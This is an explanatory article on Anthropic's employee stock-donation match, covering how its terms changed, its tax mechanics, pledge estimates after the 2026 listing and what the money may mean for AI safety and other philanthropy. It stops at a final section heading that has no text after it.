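# Anthropic's employee equity donation match and its effect on AI safety philanthropy

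## How the match works and how its terms changed

When employees of Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, give some of their company stock to charity, Anthropic adds more of its own stock to the gift. For employees who joined in 2024 or earlier, it adds three shares for each share given, on up to half of their equity. For those who joined later, it adds one share for each share given, on up to a quarter of their equity.

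For several years, the match was a perk attached to stock that hardly anyone could sell. When Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, pledges that staff had made years earlier became worth tens of billions of dollars on paper. Because of who the employees are, much of that money may go to AI safety, which is work to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm.

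Many of them are close to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the causes where money does the most good. Its followers give mostly to global health, animal welfare and AI safety, and some take well-paid jobs mainly to give the pay away. The company's founders have long shared this interest. In AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, recalls a car ride with Dario Amodei, now the chief executive, when both were doctoral students, which they spent discussing which charitable causes could do the most good. The founders have since kept their distance from the EA label in interviews, but one would expect a company whose early staff took that question seriously to offer a match like this.

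### Why employees give stock and not cash

Like most technology start-ups, Anthropic pays its people partly in stock. A new employee receives an equity grant, which is either shares or the right to buy shares at a fixed price, and earns it ("vests" it) over several years. Someone who leaves early keeps only the part that has vested. While the company was private, staff who wanted to sell vested shares mostly had to wait for a tender offer, an organised chance to sell some of them at a set price.

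Donating shares saves a lot of tax compared with selling them and donating the cash. Suppose an early employee holds stock that cost her almost nothing and is now worth $100,000. If she sells, she owes capital gains tax on nearly all of it. At the top rates, she pays 23.8% to the federal government and 13.3% to California, which leaves about $63,000 to give. If she donates the shares instead, nobody pays tax on the gain and the charity gets the full $100,000. She can also deduct the full $100,000 from her taxable income if she has held the shares for more than a year.

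A donor can deduct gifts of stock only up to 30% of her income in any one year, though she can carry the unused deduction forward for five more years. If her stock is worth far more than her salary, she can still lose much of the deduction. An engineer who earns $400,000 and gives away $5 million of shares can deduct $120,000 a year for six years, or $720,000 in all, and loses the rest. She can avoid some of the loss by selling other stock in the same years, which raises her income and therefore the cap, so it makes sense for employees to plan their gifts and sales together.

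Most of this giving runs through donor-advised funds (DAFs), which are accounts held at a charity. Donors get a tax deduction as soon as they contribute assets. They cannot take the assets back, but they can wait as long as they like before recommending grants to operating charities. Unlike private foundations, which must pay out about 5% of their assets each year, DAFs have no minimum payout. AsiaOne names Daffy as one of the DAF providers Anthropic works with.

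While Anthropic was private, DAFs also had a tax advantage over foundations. A donor who gives private-company stock to her own foundation can generally deduct only what she paid for it, which for early employees was close to nothing. If she gives the same stock to a DAF, she can deduct its market value. But an employee can pledge stock in one year, move it into a DAF in another, and recommend the first grant much later, so a large pledge total is weak evidence of how much charities have received.

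### From three shares to one

By February 2023, Anthropic's job listings offered to match equity donations 3:1, on up to 50% of the employee's equity grant. The match was optional and listed with the other benefits.

Around the start of 2025, the careers page listed a smaller match of 1:1 on up to 25% of the equity grant. The press was then reporting that Anthropic was in talks to raise money at a $60 billion valuation. Outsiders who remembered the earlier listings asked why the company had cut the match and whether existing employees would lose the old terms.

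Anthropic staff have said publicly that employees who joined in 2024 or earlier keep the 3:1 match on up to half of their equity, while those who joined from 2025 on have the 1:1 match on up to a quarter. The seven co-founders are not eligible for either match.

A grant worth $1 million shows how much changed.

| | Joined in 2024 or earlier | Joined from 2025 on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Match ratio | 3:1 | 1:1 |
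| Largest gift the company will match | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| Stock the company adds | $1,500,000 | $250,000 |
| Total to charity | $2,000,000 | $500,000 |

The maximum charity can receive from the grant fell fourfold, and the company's maximum contribution fell sixfold. A new employee can still give half of her grant, but the company matches only the first half of that gift. Charity then gets $750,000, compared with $2 million for the same gift under the earlier terms.

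Taxes make the old offer look even more generous. If an employee in the top tax brackets sold $500,000 of stock that had cost her almost nothing, she would keep about $315,000. If she gives the stock away instead, the deduction can save her up to $175,000 in federal tax, at the 35% rate that top-bracket donors can claim from 2026. With the full saving, the gift costs her about $140,000 in spendable money and, with the match, puts $2 million into charity, or about $14 for every dollar she gives up. Under the newer terms, the figure is about $7. Few people will do quite this well. The 30% cap delays or wastes part of the deduction for many of them, and employees who received shares outright paid income tax on their value at the time, so they have less capital gains tax to avoid by donating.

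Anthropic does not appear to have explained publicly why it cut the match. The likeliest reason is cost. Under the old terms, each dollar of stock granted to a new employee could require up to $1.50 in matching stock, so the grant and match together could cost other shareholders $2.50. Under the new terms, the maximum is $1.25. Anthropic could afford the old terms when it was small and full of people who had joined partly for altruistic reasons. By the time of the listing it had 5,300 employees, and offering all of them the 3:1 match would have meant giving away a much larger share of the company. This explanation is a guess based on the arithmetic, and Anthropic may have had other reasons, such as no longer needing the match to attract recruits.

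The same arithmetic probably explains why the founders are not in the program. They have separately made a non-binding promise to give away 80% of their equity. AsiaOne valued that 80% at $112 billion at the listing price, which makes all their equity worth about $140 billion. If the founders had qualified for the old match, they could have claimed up to $210 billion in matching stock, or around 14% of the company.

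The cut reduced the total match less than the table might suggest, because early employees hold so much of the stock. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, cites the news site TechCrunch's estimates that employees have pledged about $23 billion of stock and that these pledges would draw about $53 billion in matches, or about 2.3 matching shares for each pledged one. If both estimates are roughly right, around two-thirds of the pledged stock is on the old terms, even though the company has hired many people since 2024. The new ratio will matter more as later employees vest their grants and decide what to do with them.

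### Giving away stock that nobody could sell

A charity can't pay this month's salaries with private stock. Manifund's *Proposal Anthropic equity swap*, written when Anthropic was valued at $60 billion, described a way around this. Manifund runs a platform for funding charitable projects. In the proposal's example, an employee named Alice wants to give $100,000 to MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers. She puts in $25,000 of her own stock, and Anthropic's 3:1 match brings the total to $100,000. Manifund then finds a second donor who has cash set aside for charity and wants some of it to rise and fall with Anthropic's valuation. MATS gets the cash at once, and the second donor takes over Alice's interest in the stock, which stays in a DAF-like account until someone can sell it.

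Under the old ratio, Alice needs only $25,000 in stock to fund a $100,000 gift. But giving early could mean forgoing a much larger gift later. Anthropic listed at about 25 times the valuation in the example, so even after dilution from new share issues, the second donor's charities would have ended up with many times what MATS received. Whether the swap is a bad deal for Alice depends on how much more a dollar for AI safety research could do in 2025 than in 2027, and people who expect powerful AI soon tend to think it could do a lot more.

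Anthropic's employees were still better placed to donate equity than some of their peers. Shares in a private company usually cannot be transferred without the company's consent, even as a gift, and OpenAI staff who wanted to donate equity had to wait for permission. Anthropic's program let employees donate shares and matched their donations years before there was a public market for the shares.

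### What the company hands over

Anthropic pays the match in Class N stock. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it lists, describes Class N shares as having the same rights as ordinary Class A shares except on voting and conversion. They carry no vote, and they generally convert into Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. This is close to ideal for a charity, which can sell the stock for the price of an ordinary share and loses little by having no vote. It also lets Anthropic give charities billions of dollars of matching stock without giving them any say in how the company runs.

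The match also costs the other shareholders. A company that gives away its own stock spends no cash, but each existing share then represents a slightly smaller part of the business, and the company has to record the value of the gift as an expense. Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, reported that such a non-cash expense appeared in the figures Anthropic gave to prospective investors before the listing. Anthropic can defend this cost more easily than most companies can because it is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

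Employees make their matched pledges to 501(c)(3) charities, US non-profits that can receive tax-deductible gifts but may lobby only within limits and may not support candidates. This excludes some things a donor worried about AI might want to fund, such as election campaigns or the heavier lobbying that a 501(c)(4) group can do. An employee on the old terms can turn $100 of stock into $400 for a charity or give the $100 to a political group with no match. To prefer the political gift, even before counting the tax deduction, she would have to believe that a political dollar does more than four times as much good as a charitable one. An employee on the new terms would have to believe only that it does more than twice as much. The cut therefore also made political giving relatively more attractive to newer staff, though probably nobody at Anthropic intended that.

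The match is separate from the Public Benefit Fund, which Anthropic set up in October 2026. Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to the fund, subject to stockholder approval, and said its board could add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so Anthropic decides where its money goes. The match starts with an employee donating her own stock. Once her shares are in a DAF, the charity that runs the account owns them and she advises on the grants.

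The most authoritative source for the terms is the plan documents, which Anthropic filed with the S-1 as exhibit 10.7. Canelakes reported from them that the company matches donations 3-for-1 for longer-tenured employees and 1-for-1 for newer ones, and she put participation at about half of the staff. Her account agrees with the job listings and with what employees have said. The two-tier match is now documented in a securities filing, where a false statement can bring legal liability, so evidence for it no longer depends on a careers page that the company could edit at any time.

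The boundary between the two tiers is less clear. According to one account, anyone who joined by the end of 2024 gets the 3:1 ratio. According to another, employees must have both joined and pledged while that ratio was on offer, so someone who joined in 2023 but delayed pledging might lose it. It is also unclear whether the ratio covers further grants that early employees received after 2024, since the old offer applied to a share of "your equity grant" and a long-serving employee may have several.

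The rules for people who leave also matter because Anthropic, founded in 2021, has many former employees, some of whom hold stock from when its price was lowest. Public accounts of the program do not cover whether a former employee's pledge is still matched, or whether an employee can withdraw a pledge before the shares are transferred. Both points would need to be checked in the text of exhibit 10.7. A donor cannot take back stock that is already in a DAF, whether or not she stays at Anthropic.

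## How much money is pledged and when it can move

Anthropic does not appear to have published the total amount of stock its employees have pledged. The usual figure, $23 billion, is a journalists' estimate. Some related figures are more certain. The company's accounts record what the match has cost so far, the S-1 lists the founders' shareholdings, and the shares have had a market price since November 2026. Because the pledges are in shares, their value depends on that price, and the company's valuation rose about 25-fold between a buyback in 2025 and the listing.

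### How the stock gained value and became saleable

In the 2025 buyback, Anthropic bought stock from its employees at a valuation of $61.5 billion. Each employee could sell up to 20% of their holdings, with a maximum of $2 million, so someone with $50 million of stock could sell only 4% of it. The earliest staff, who had the largest holdings and the best match ratio, still had nearly all their wealth in Anthropic afterward.

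In February 2026, Anthropic arranged a tender offer for staff to sell up to $6 billion in shares. It had just raised money at a valuation of $380 billion, so the offer covered less than 2% of the company. Augment, a marketplace for private-company shares, lists that round and an earlier one at $183 billion in its profile *Anthropic's S-1*. The next round, in May 2026, valued the company at $965 billion, as Fortune's *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (2026) also reported.

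| Date | Event | Company valuation | Value of a stake worth $1 million at the buyback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | Buyback from employees | $61.5 billion | $1 million |
| September 2025 | Funding round | $183 billion | $3 million |
| February 2026 | Funding round and tender offer | $380 billion | $6 million |
| May 2026 | Funding round | $965 billion | $16 million |
| November 2026 | Stock market listing | About $1.5 trillion | $24 million |

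The last column is not adjusted for the new shares Anthropic issued over the period, so employees gained somewhat less than it shows. Even so, someone who sold the full $2 million in 2025 gave up stock that would have been worth roughly $40 million at the listing. A charity that sold donated shares that year missed the same rise.

The price per share is more useful than the valuation for working out what a pledge is worth. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the founders' 1.69 billion shares at $99.3 billion using the latest private price, which works out to about $59 a share. Anthropic then sold 980 million shares to the public at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 range it had marketed.

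The share price has fluctuated since. According to Canelakes, the stock opened at $111.50 on November 19, closed that day at $97.17 and fell to $87.64 by the end of its third session. By December 4 it was roughly $120, about 45% above the offer price. The value of an unchanged pledge therefore rose by more than a third between November 23 and December 4.

### What the match has cost so far

Weinberg reported that the match cost Anthropic about $540 million in 2025 and $125 million in the first quarter of 2026, and put the cost from October 2025 through March 2026 at more than $660 million. Subtracting the first-quarter cost leaves at least $535 million for October to December, so nearly all of the 2025 cost fell in those three months.

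Taxes may explain some of this. American donors often give in December to get a deduction for that year, and those in the top bracket had an extra reason to give in 2025, because the rate at which they could deduct fell from 37% to 35% in 2026. Anthropic may also have opened a window for transferring shares late in the year. The timing alone doesn't show which mattered more.

Anthropic creates new shares to pay the match, which dilutes its other shareholders. The estimate discussed below implies a full match of about 560 million shares. If Anthropic adds those to about 18 billion existing shares, an investor who owned 1% of the company would end up with about 0.97%. The shares that employees donate already exist, so giving them away doesn't dilute anyone.

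Investors who bought at $83 may have already allowed for some of this dilution. The $1.5 trillion valuation is fully diluted, meaning it counts some shares the company has promised but not yet issued. If those include the matching shares, the future match will dilute these investors less than calculated.

For the quarters after March 2026, the available figures give only a rough ceiling. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report by the technology news site The Register on Anthropic's results for the first half of the year. The company made an operating loss of $693 million, but an operating profit of $1.6 billion by its own adjusted measure, which therefore leaves out about $2.3 billion of costs.

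Companies usually leave non-cash costs out of such measures, so the match is probably part of that $2.3 billion. If it is, the match cost no more than about $2.2 billion in the second quarter, and probably much less, because stock paid to employees normally makes up much of this kind of adjustment. Anthropic reported a much larger net loss for the half-year, $80.7 billion, but that figure is a poor guide to its giving because $72.4 billion of it was an accounting adjustment tied to the company's rising valuation.

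### What employees have pledged

TechCrunch's estimates of $23 billion in pledged stock and $53 billion in matches assume a price of about $95 a share, as Canelakes noted. At that price, they amount to about 242 million pledged shares and 558 million matching shares, for a total of 800 million, or a little over 4% of the company.

The number of shares is a better guide than the dollar figure because it doesn't change with the share price. The 800 million shares were worth $66 billion at the listing price of $83 and about $96 billion at the early December price. For comparison, Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025.

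The average match of 2.3 shares per share pledged implies that about two-thirds of the pledged stock is on the old 3:1 terms. If f is the fraction matched 3:1 and the rest is matched 1:1, then 3f + (1 − f) = 2.3, so f = 0.65. If some employees have pledged more than the company will match, early employees' fraction of the pledged stock must be higher, because the unmatched stock lowers the average.

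About half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees, or roughly 2,650 people, take part. At $95 a share, their average pledge would be worth nearly $9 million before the match, but the typical pledge is probably much smaller. An engineer who joined in 2022 may have pledged many times the typical amount, while a recent hire may have pledged stock that will take years to vest.

The $23 billion estimate seems plausible. If everyone in the program has pledged exactly as much as Anthropic will match, which is half of their equity for early staff and a quarter for later staff, the estimate implies that together they own about 650 million shares, or less than 4% of the company. Employees of large start-ups often hold more than 10% between them, so the estimate does not require Anthropic's staff to own an unusually large share. It could still be off by many billions of dollars, since it depends on how much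 stock people hold and what part of it they have pledged.

The recorded cost of the match is small beside an estimated $53 billion, partly because Anthropic's stock was worth much less when the company booked the cost. If share value rose in proportion to the company's valuation, a share worth $59 in May 2026 was worth roughly $11 at the $183 billion valuation and $23 at the $380 billion one. At those prices, the $665 million that Anthropic had recorded by the end of March would have paid for 30 to 60 million shares. This crude calculation suggests that the company had by then accounted for only about 5% to 11% of the estimated match.

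If Anthropic records the cost of the match as donations go through, another 500 million matching shares would add $60 billion in expenses at the early December price. The company's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, according to the CNBC report that Tsai quotes. Anthropic would pay none of the $60 billion in cash, but investors who look only at net profit would see a very large loss.

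Earlier forecasts of employee giving were far lower. Chen guessed early on that employees would give about $90 million a year before matching. The gap is smaller than it looks, because that is a yearly figure and the $23 billion is a total that employees may give over many years.

Most of the remaining gap comes from the share price. At the $61.5 billion valuation of the 2025 buyback, the stock employees have now pledged would have been worth between $800 million and $1 billion. Spread over ten years, that is $80 million to $100 million a year, very close to Chen's guess. Chen may have reached the number in another way, and some of these shares went to people who joined later. But a forecaster in 2025 could have judged employees' generosity correctly and still been more than 20 times too low, only because they didn't expect the company to become so valuable.

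### The founders' pledge and the Public Benefit Fund

The seven co-founders have promised more than all the other employees combined, but their promise is weaker. Dario Amodei set out the pledge in a January 2026 essay, arguing that people who get rich from AI have a responsibility to deal with its economic consequences. Eighty percent of the founders' 1.69 billion shares is about 1.35 billion. Sataua valued these shares at $79.4 billion before the listing, and they were worth $112 billion at $83 a share.

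The share count comes from the S-1, so it is much firmer than the estimate for employees. Whether the founders will give the shares away is less certain. According to Canelakes, the S-1 describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and leaves the timing, amounts and recipients open. Each founder could legally give nothing, or could give to operating charities, set up a private foundation or use a DAF.

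Anthropic's founders can give away most of their shares with little loss of control, unlike many technology founders, whose control depends on shares with extra votes. Anthropic's founders jointly own the Founder LLC, which holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally and no claim on profits. A founder stays in the LLC by keeping at least 2% of the Class A shares he or she held at the listing. Sataua pointed out that a founder could therefore give away 98% of that stake and still help decide how to vote the Class F share.

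This control is limited because the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, can elect a majority of the board (Anthropic). Still, the arrangement removes one of the usual reasons for founders to hold on to their stock. This makes the pledge somewhat easier to believe, though it also means the founders would give up less by fulfilling it.

Anthropic controls a third pool, the Public Benefit Fund. It put 846.8 million shares into the fund, or 5% of its fully diluted shares as of June 30, 2026. None of that stock may go to lobbying or political giving (Anthropic). The company says it may use the fund for large donations to non-profits and direct payments to particular groups of people, such as workers who lose out to AI, so AI safety groups may not receive much of it.

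The fund may soon get bigger. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch report that the baseline for adding more stock is the $83 listing price. With that baseline, the board could add another 2% of the company once the shares reach about $124.50, only a few dollars above the early December price. The added stock would be worth more than $40 billion.

| Share price | Employee pledges | Company match | Founders' pledge | Public Benefit Fund |
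| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About $59 (May 2026 round) | $14 billion | $33 billion | $79 billion | $50 billion |
| $83 (listing) | $20 billion | $46 billion | $112 billion | $70 billion |
| $95 (early in first day's trading) | $23 billion | $53 billion | $128 billion | $80 billion |
| About $120 (December 4, 2026) | $29 billion | $67 billion | $163 billion | $102 billion |

The figures for employee pledges and the match are based on TechCrunch's estimate, while those for the founders and the fund use share counts from the S-1. Press totals differ partly because reporters include different items. TechCrunch's widely repeated $156 billion covers the employee pledges, the match and the fund at $95 a share, but not the founders.

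Anthropic also makes ordinary corporate gifts, which are much smaller. In November 2026 it pledged $50 million to a donor-advised fund at the San Francisco Foundation to support Bay Area non-profits through 2027. The first $500,000 went to a food bank, a winter shelter and two other local causes.

### When the shares can be sold

When Anthropic listed, most holders agreed to a lock-up of up to 180 days that covers gifts as well as sales. Counted from the prospectus of November 18, 2026, it should end by about May 17, 2027, but it could end sooner if the company reports its first-quarter results before then. The Associated Press reported that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. They therefore can't yet move most of their pledged stock into a DAF.

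The delay will let many donors sell and give in the same tax year, which raises the cap on their deductions. But a charity that hoped to hire people with this money in early 2027 will probably have to wait.

The founders have a longer lock-up of up to 365 days, which would run to November 18, 2027. It could end earlier, after the company's third-quarter results, and the founders may be able to sell part of their stock after about 180 days. Anthropic has not announced when the Public Benefit Fund will start paying out.

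Some employees put shares into donor-advised funds before the listing, but the charities that run those funds may not be able to sell the shares yet either. While Anthropic was private, the charities generally had to wait for a tender offer or find a buyer the company would accept. Now that the company is public, the lock-up probably applies to donated shares too, because lock-up agreements normally bind anyone who received the stock as a gift. Until the lock-up ends, these funds may have little cash for grants.

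The size of the pledges could itself cause problems after the lock-up ends. DAF providers usually sell donated stock soon after they receive it. The 800 million shares in TechCrunch's estimate are about four-fifths of the number Anthropic sold in its record offering, and employees and early investors can sell their own shares at about the same time. Some of the pledged stock may not have vested by then, which would spread the sales out. If many DAFs sell at once, they may push the price down, but if they wait, the amount they can grant will depend on a single volatile stock. A fall from $120 to the $83 offer price would cut the value of the employee pledges and the match by about $30 billion.

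## What the money is expected to do, and how earlier fortunes compare

Even a small part of the pledged stock would be a lot of money for AI safety groups. At the listing price, the employee pledges and the company match were together worth about $66 billion. If donors paid out 5% of that, the annual minimum for a private foundation, charities would receive $3.3 billion a year. Less than a twentieth of that would match what the field's largest funder gave to technical AI safety research in 2025.

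### Who funds AI safety now

That funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It makes grants and advises wealthy donors, and most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It also funds global health, animal welfare and several other causes.

Published totals for Coefficient's giving differ. The Associated Press reports that it has given more than $8 billion since 2014. In March 2026, Transformer reported in *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* that the founders' pledge, then worth $37.8 billion, was nearly ten times Coefficient's lifetime giving, which implies a total of about $4 billion.

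The figures differ mostly because they come from different dates. Coefficient Giving reported a total of over $4 billion in February 2026, according to InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups and their funders. Coefficient's home page listed over $5 billion by June, and its press page listed over $8 billion by November. The last increase is oddly large, since Coefficient directed only a little over $1 billion in all of 2025. The June figure may have been out of date, or Coefficient may have changed what it counts. At the listing price, the founders' pledge is about 14 times the newest figure, $8 billion.

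Only part of this money goes to AI. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that its grants for technical AI safety (research on AI systems rather than on policy) rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. There doesn't seem to be a reliable total for the whole field, but an estimate from early 2025 attributed more than half of all philanthropic AI safety funding to Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. If that share also held for technical research, all donors together gave roughly $300 million at most for it in 2025.

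Coefficient considers this concentration a problem. In October 2025 it published a post asking other funders to enter AI safety and "correct our blind spots and make new bets", as Transformer reported. Transformer is itself an example of the concentration, since it gets most of its funding from Coefficient.

More money won't help much if grantmakers don't have time to give it away. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, wrote in the same 2026 letter that supporting existing groups and helping to create new ones compete for grantmakers' limited time. He warned that, as a result, Coefficient's AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026. One of its grantmakers has guessed that only 30 to 60 people in the world seriously evaluate AI safety grants. Through a program called Project Tailwind, Coefficient began looking in September for founders to start ambitious new AI safety projects.

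### How much money forecasters expect

In the best-known forecast, *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026), Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that AI companies had created about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Africa Jobs Fund's *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy in Africa* quotes the breakdown as $220 billion for the OpenAI Foundation (which owns 26% of OpenAI), $90 billion for Anthropic's founders and $60 billion for Anthropic's employees. Spending 10% of these assets each year would give charities $37 billion, about 6% of all American giving in 2025.

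Only $6 billion of that would come from Anthropic's employees. The total also depends on Anthropic's share price. At the early December price, the founders' pledge and the matched employee pledges would raise her estimate to about $48 billion a year, even if OpenAI's value stayed the same.

Berger gave a similar figure, about $40 billion a year, in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. This isn't independent support for Ransohoff's forecast, because Berger had already gone through her essay in July, at a public discussion published as Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*. He found its inputs, $400 billion in assets and 10% annual spending, plausible but highly uncertain. Stan (2026) noted in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Berger's figure was a projection, not a commitment.

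The spending rate is the weaker input. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, replied to Berger that the wealthy have tended to give only 1% to 1.5% of their total wealth a year. At that rate, $370 billion would produce about $4 billion to $6 billion a year. But Ransohoff applied her rate only to money that its owners had already promised to charity. Reich's figure is a better guide to the founders, who can still change their minds, than to employees whose shares are already in donor-advised funds.

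DAFs pay out an average of about 15% to 20% of their assets a year, according to figures Reich and Berger discussed. Reich objected that some accounts pay out nothing for years, which the average doesn't show. He also said AI donors might give faster, because someone who expects AI to transform the world within ten years has little reason to save money for later. Adam Nash, who runs the DAF provider Daffy, told the Associated Press that people in AI are already giving, though he has a business interest in saying so.

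### The case for giving before the money arrives

In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (December 2025), Jeff Kaufman argued that if charities will soon have far more money, a donor can do more good by giving now. Kaufman, who runs a project to detect new pandemics early, usually gives away half his income and was considering drawing on his savings to give more.

In his example, other donors will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 could split it evenly between the two years or give it all now. The second $100,000 would increase the charity's funding by 9% if given this year but by only 1% if given next year. The charity also needs time to hire and plan before it can use $10 million well, so early money may help it spend the later money better.

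MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers, is an example of what an early grant can do. Coefficient first funded it in 2019, with a $250,000 grant, when it was a side project run by students. Its first cohort had five fellows, and it now runs several cohorts a year of around 100. Coefficient picked this example from among its successes, so it doesn't show what early grants usually achieve.

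The argument for giving early holds even with a fair amount of doubt about whether the money will come. Suppose each 1% added to a charity's budget does about the same amount of good. In Kaufman's example, the $100,000 does nearly nine times as much good this year as next. If the windfall never comes and other donors give $1 million in both years, giving everything now is slightly worse than splitting it between the two years, but the loss is about a ninth of the possible gain. Giving early is therefore better if the donor thinks the windfall has more than about a 10% chance of arriving.

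She needs to be more careful if other funding could fall. Suppose other donors will either give $10 million next year or cut back to $500,000. If they cut back, $100,000 that she had saved would increase the charity's funding by a fifth. Giving everything now is then better only if the chance of the $10 million is more than about 55%.

A fall like this is possible because the old and new donors depend on the same industry. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose something like 80% of their value within two years. One commenter said that Claude estimated the chance at 10% and that their own guess would be higher, if anything. Chen suspected that Moskovitz and other established funders were also heavily exposed to AI. Moskovitz and Tuna were early investors in Anthropic, though they moved that stake into a non-profit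 in 2025.

The case for giving early also depends on the new donors supporting the causes the early donor cares about. Someone who funds protests against AI companies, for example, has less reason to expect help from Anthropic's staff. The case also depends on extra money doing less good as a charity or a field grows. This is less certain in AI safety than Kaufman's example suggests, because Coefficient staff judged that their technical grants did about as much good per dollar after the program had more than tripled in size as before. They were evaluating their own grants, but if they were right, there was less reason to give early.

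The case has become stronger in one way since Kaufman wrote. He had in mind a $300 billion valuation and a prediction market forecast of a listing around June 2027. Anthropic listed seven months before that, at five times the valuation. Most of the stock is locked up until spring, so a donor who gives to AI safety now is still giving before most of the new money arrives.

In global health, the largest funder, Coefficient, has already acted on much the same reasoning as Kaufman's. In July 2026, it raised its commitment for the year to $1 billion for programs recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective ways to save and improve lives. On November 30, it promised another $3.5 billion, bringing the total for 2026 through 2028 to $4.5 billion. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, gave the reasons: other funders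 were coming, and charities needed time to grow.

Reid acknowledged that each additional dollar does somewhat less good as funding grows. Small donors to malaria programs therefore gain less from giving early than they did a year ago, though Reid still expected GiveWell to find far more good programs than it could fund.

Granting money takes longer than pledging it. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reported $418 million in grants for 2025 and expected about $1 billion or more for 2026. Yet by Reid's count, Coefficient had funded only about $373 million of GiveWell's recommendations by the end of November. GiveWell has almost two decades of experience choosing grants, much more than most AI safety funders.

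Some charities are preparing anyway. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, has raised investment to build a supply chain for $15 phones, because it can't pay recipients who don't have a phone. Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on the welfare of wild animals, expects more support but has had contact with only a couple of Anthropic employees. Sam Anschell, who works at Coefficient, has advised groups to expect more press attention and to invest early in "high-integrity conduct". Conflict-of-interest rules and careful hiring are useful even if the gifts turn out to be small, so investing in them is safer than adding staff in anticipation of the money.

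### Research, politics and other causes

Much of the money may not go to AI safety. *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million* (Fore, 2026) reported that a podcast prompted $40 million in donations for farm animals in July 2026. That is about a quarter of what Coefficient gave to technical AI safety in all of 2025. The donors were AI workers in general, so it isn't clear how much came from Anthropic employees. According to the Treasury secretary, one of Anthropic's founders also plans to give to Trump Accounts, a US government savings program for children.

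In October, Coefficient promised future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments to a charity that buys mosquito nets, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Employees who follow advice from GiveWell or Coefficient may also give AI profits to global health. Berger expects new donors to defer to existing organizations like his "well under 50 percent" of the time, partly because about half the expected money belongs to the OpenAI Foundation.

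Within AI safety, the match favors research over politics because it covers only gifts to 501(c)(3) charities. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation can't fund election campaigns and faces tighter limits on lobbying than those charities do. Some people in the EA movement conclude that donors without a match should fund advocacy. They reason that if research groups are about to receive billions, a given sum will make a bigger difference to a small lobbying group.

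This argument is strongest for donations to candidates. US law caps what each person can give to a campaign, so a few rich employees can't replace many ordinary donors. According to Transformer, Anthropic employees had given $401,250 to four politicians' campaigns by March 2026.

The argument is weaker for 501(c)(4) groups, which can accept gifts of any size. An early employee who has already donated half her equity gets no match on further gifts, so a charity's only remaining advantage over a 501(c)(4) is the tax treatment. After the lock-up, a handful of such employees could fully fund most AI advocacy groups. Anthropic itself has also given $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safety regulation.

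### Two earlier fortunes

The EA movement has received two large technology fortunes before. Moskovitz and Tuna started their foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011, when Moskovitz was in his twenties. They chose not to hire their own grantmaking staff. Tuna recalled in a piece for Stanford PACS, a philanthropy research center, that they worked with GiveWell to build a separate team that other donors could also use. That team became Coefficient, which directed more than $200 million from other donors in 2025.

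This was a success, but it took a long time. Tuna said the couple were only now approaching the rate of giving needed to spend their whole fortune. Two people with a dedicated team needed 15 years to get that far, so Anthropic's employees are unlikely to give away most of their stock in two or three.

The second fortune belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Its charitable arm ran the Future Fund, which promised large grants quickly, many of them for AI safety. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud. Some charities never received grants they had counted on. Others faced clawbacks, which are demands to return money already received, so that FTX could repay its creditors.

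| | Good Ventures | FTX Future Fund | Anthropic employees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source of wealth | Facebook stock | A crypto exchange that misused customers' money | Stock in a company with large revenue |
| Who decides | One couple, advised by one grantmaker | A small team that relied on one main donor | About 2,650 people |
| Legal form | Private foundation | Grants from FTX's charitable arm | Stock in DAFs, and pledges not yet transferred |
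| Exposure to one asset | High at first, lower after stock sales | Almost total | Almost total until the DAFs sell |

Clawbacks are much less likely this time. Kaufman told Transformer that even if the whole AI industry collapsed, nobody would reclaim donations of stock that employees had earned legitimately. A charity that had already received cash could keep it.

But charities can repeat the other mistake of 2022, which was to hire people before they had the money to pay them. Some people left other jobs to start AI safety projects when the Future Fund appeared, and within months had to compete for much less money. Having thousands of donors protects a charity against one person's bad judgment or change of heart, but does little to protect it against a fall in Anthropic's share price, because all of the donors hold the same stock.

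### Whether donors keep their pledges

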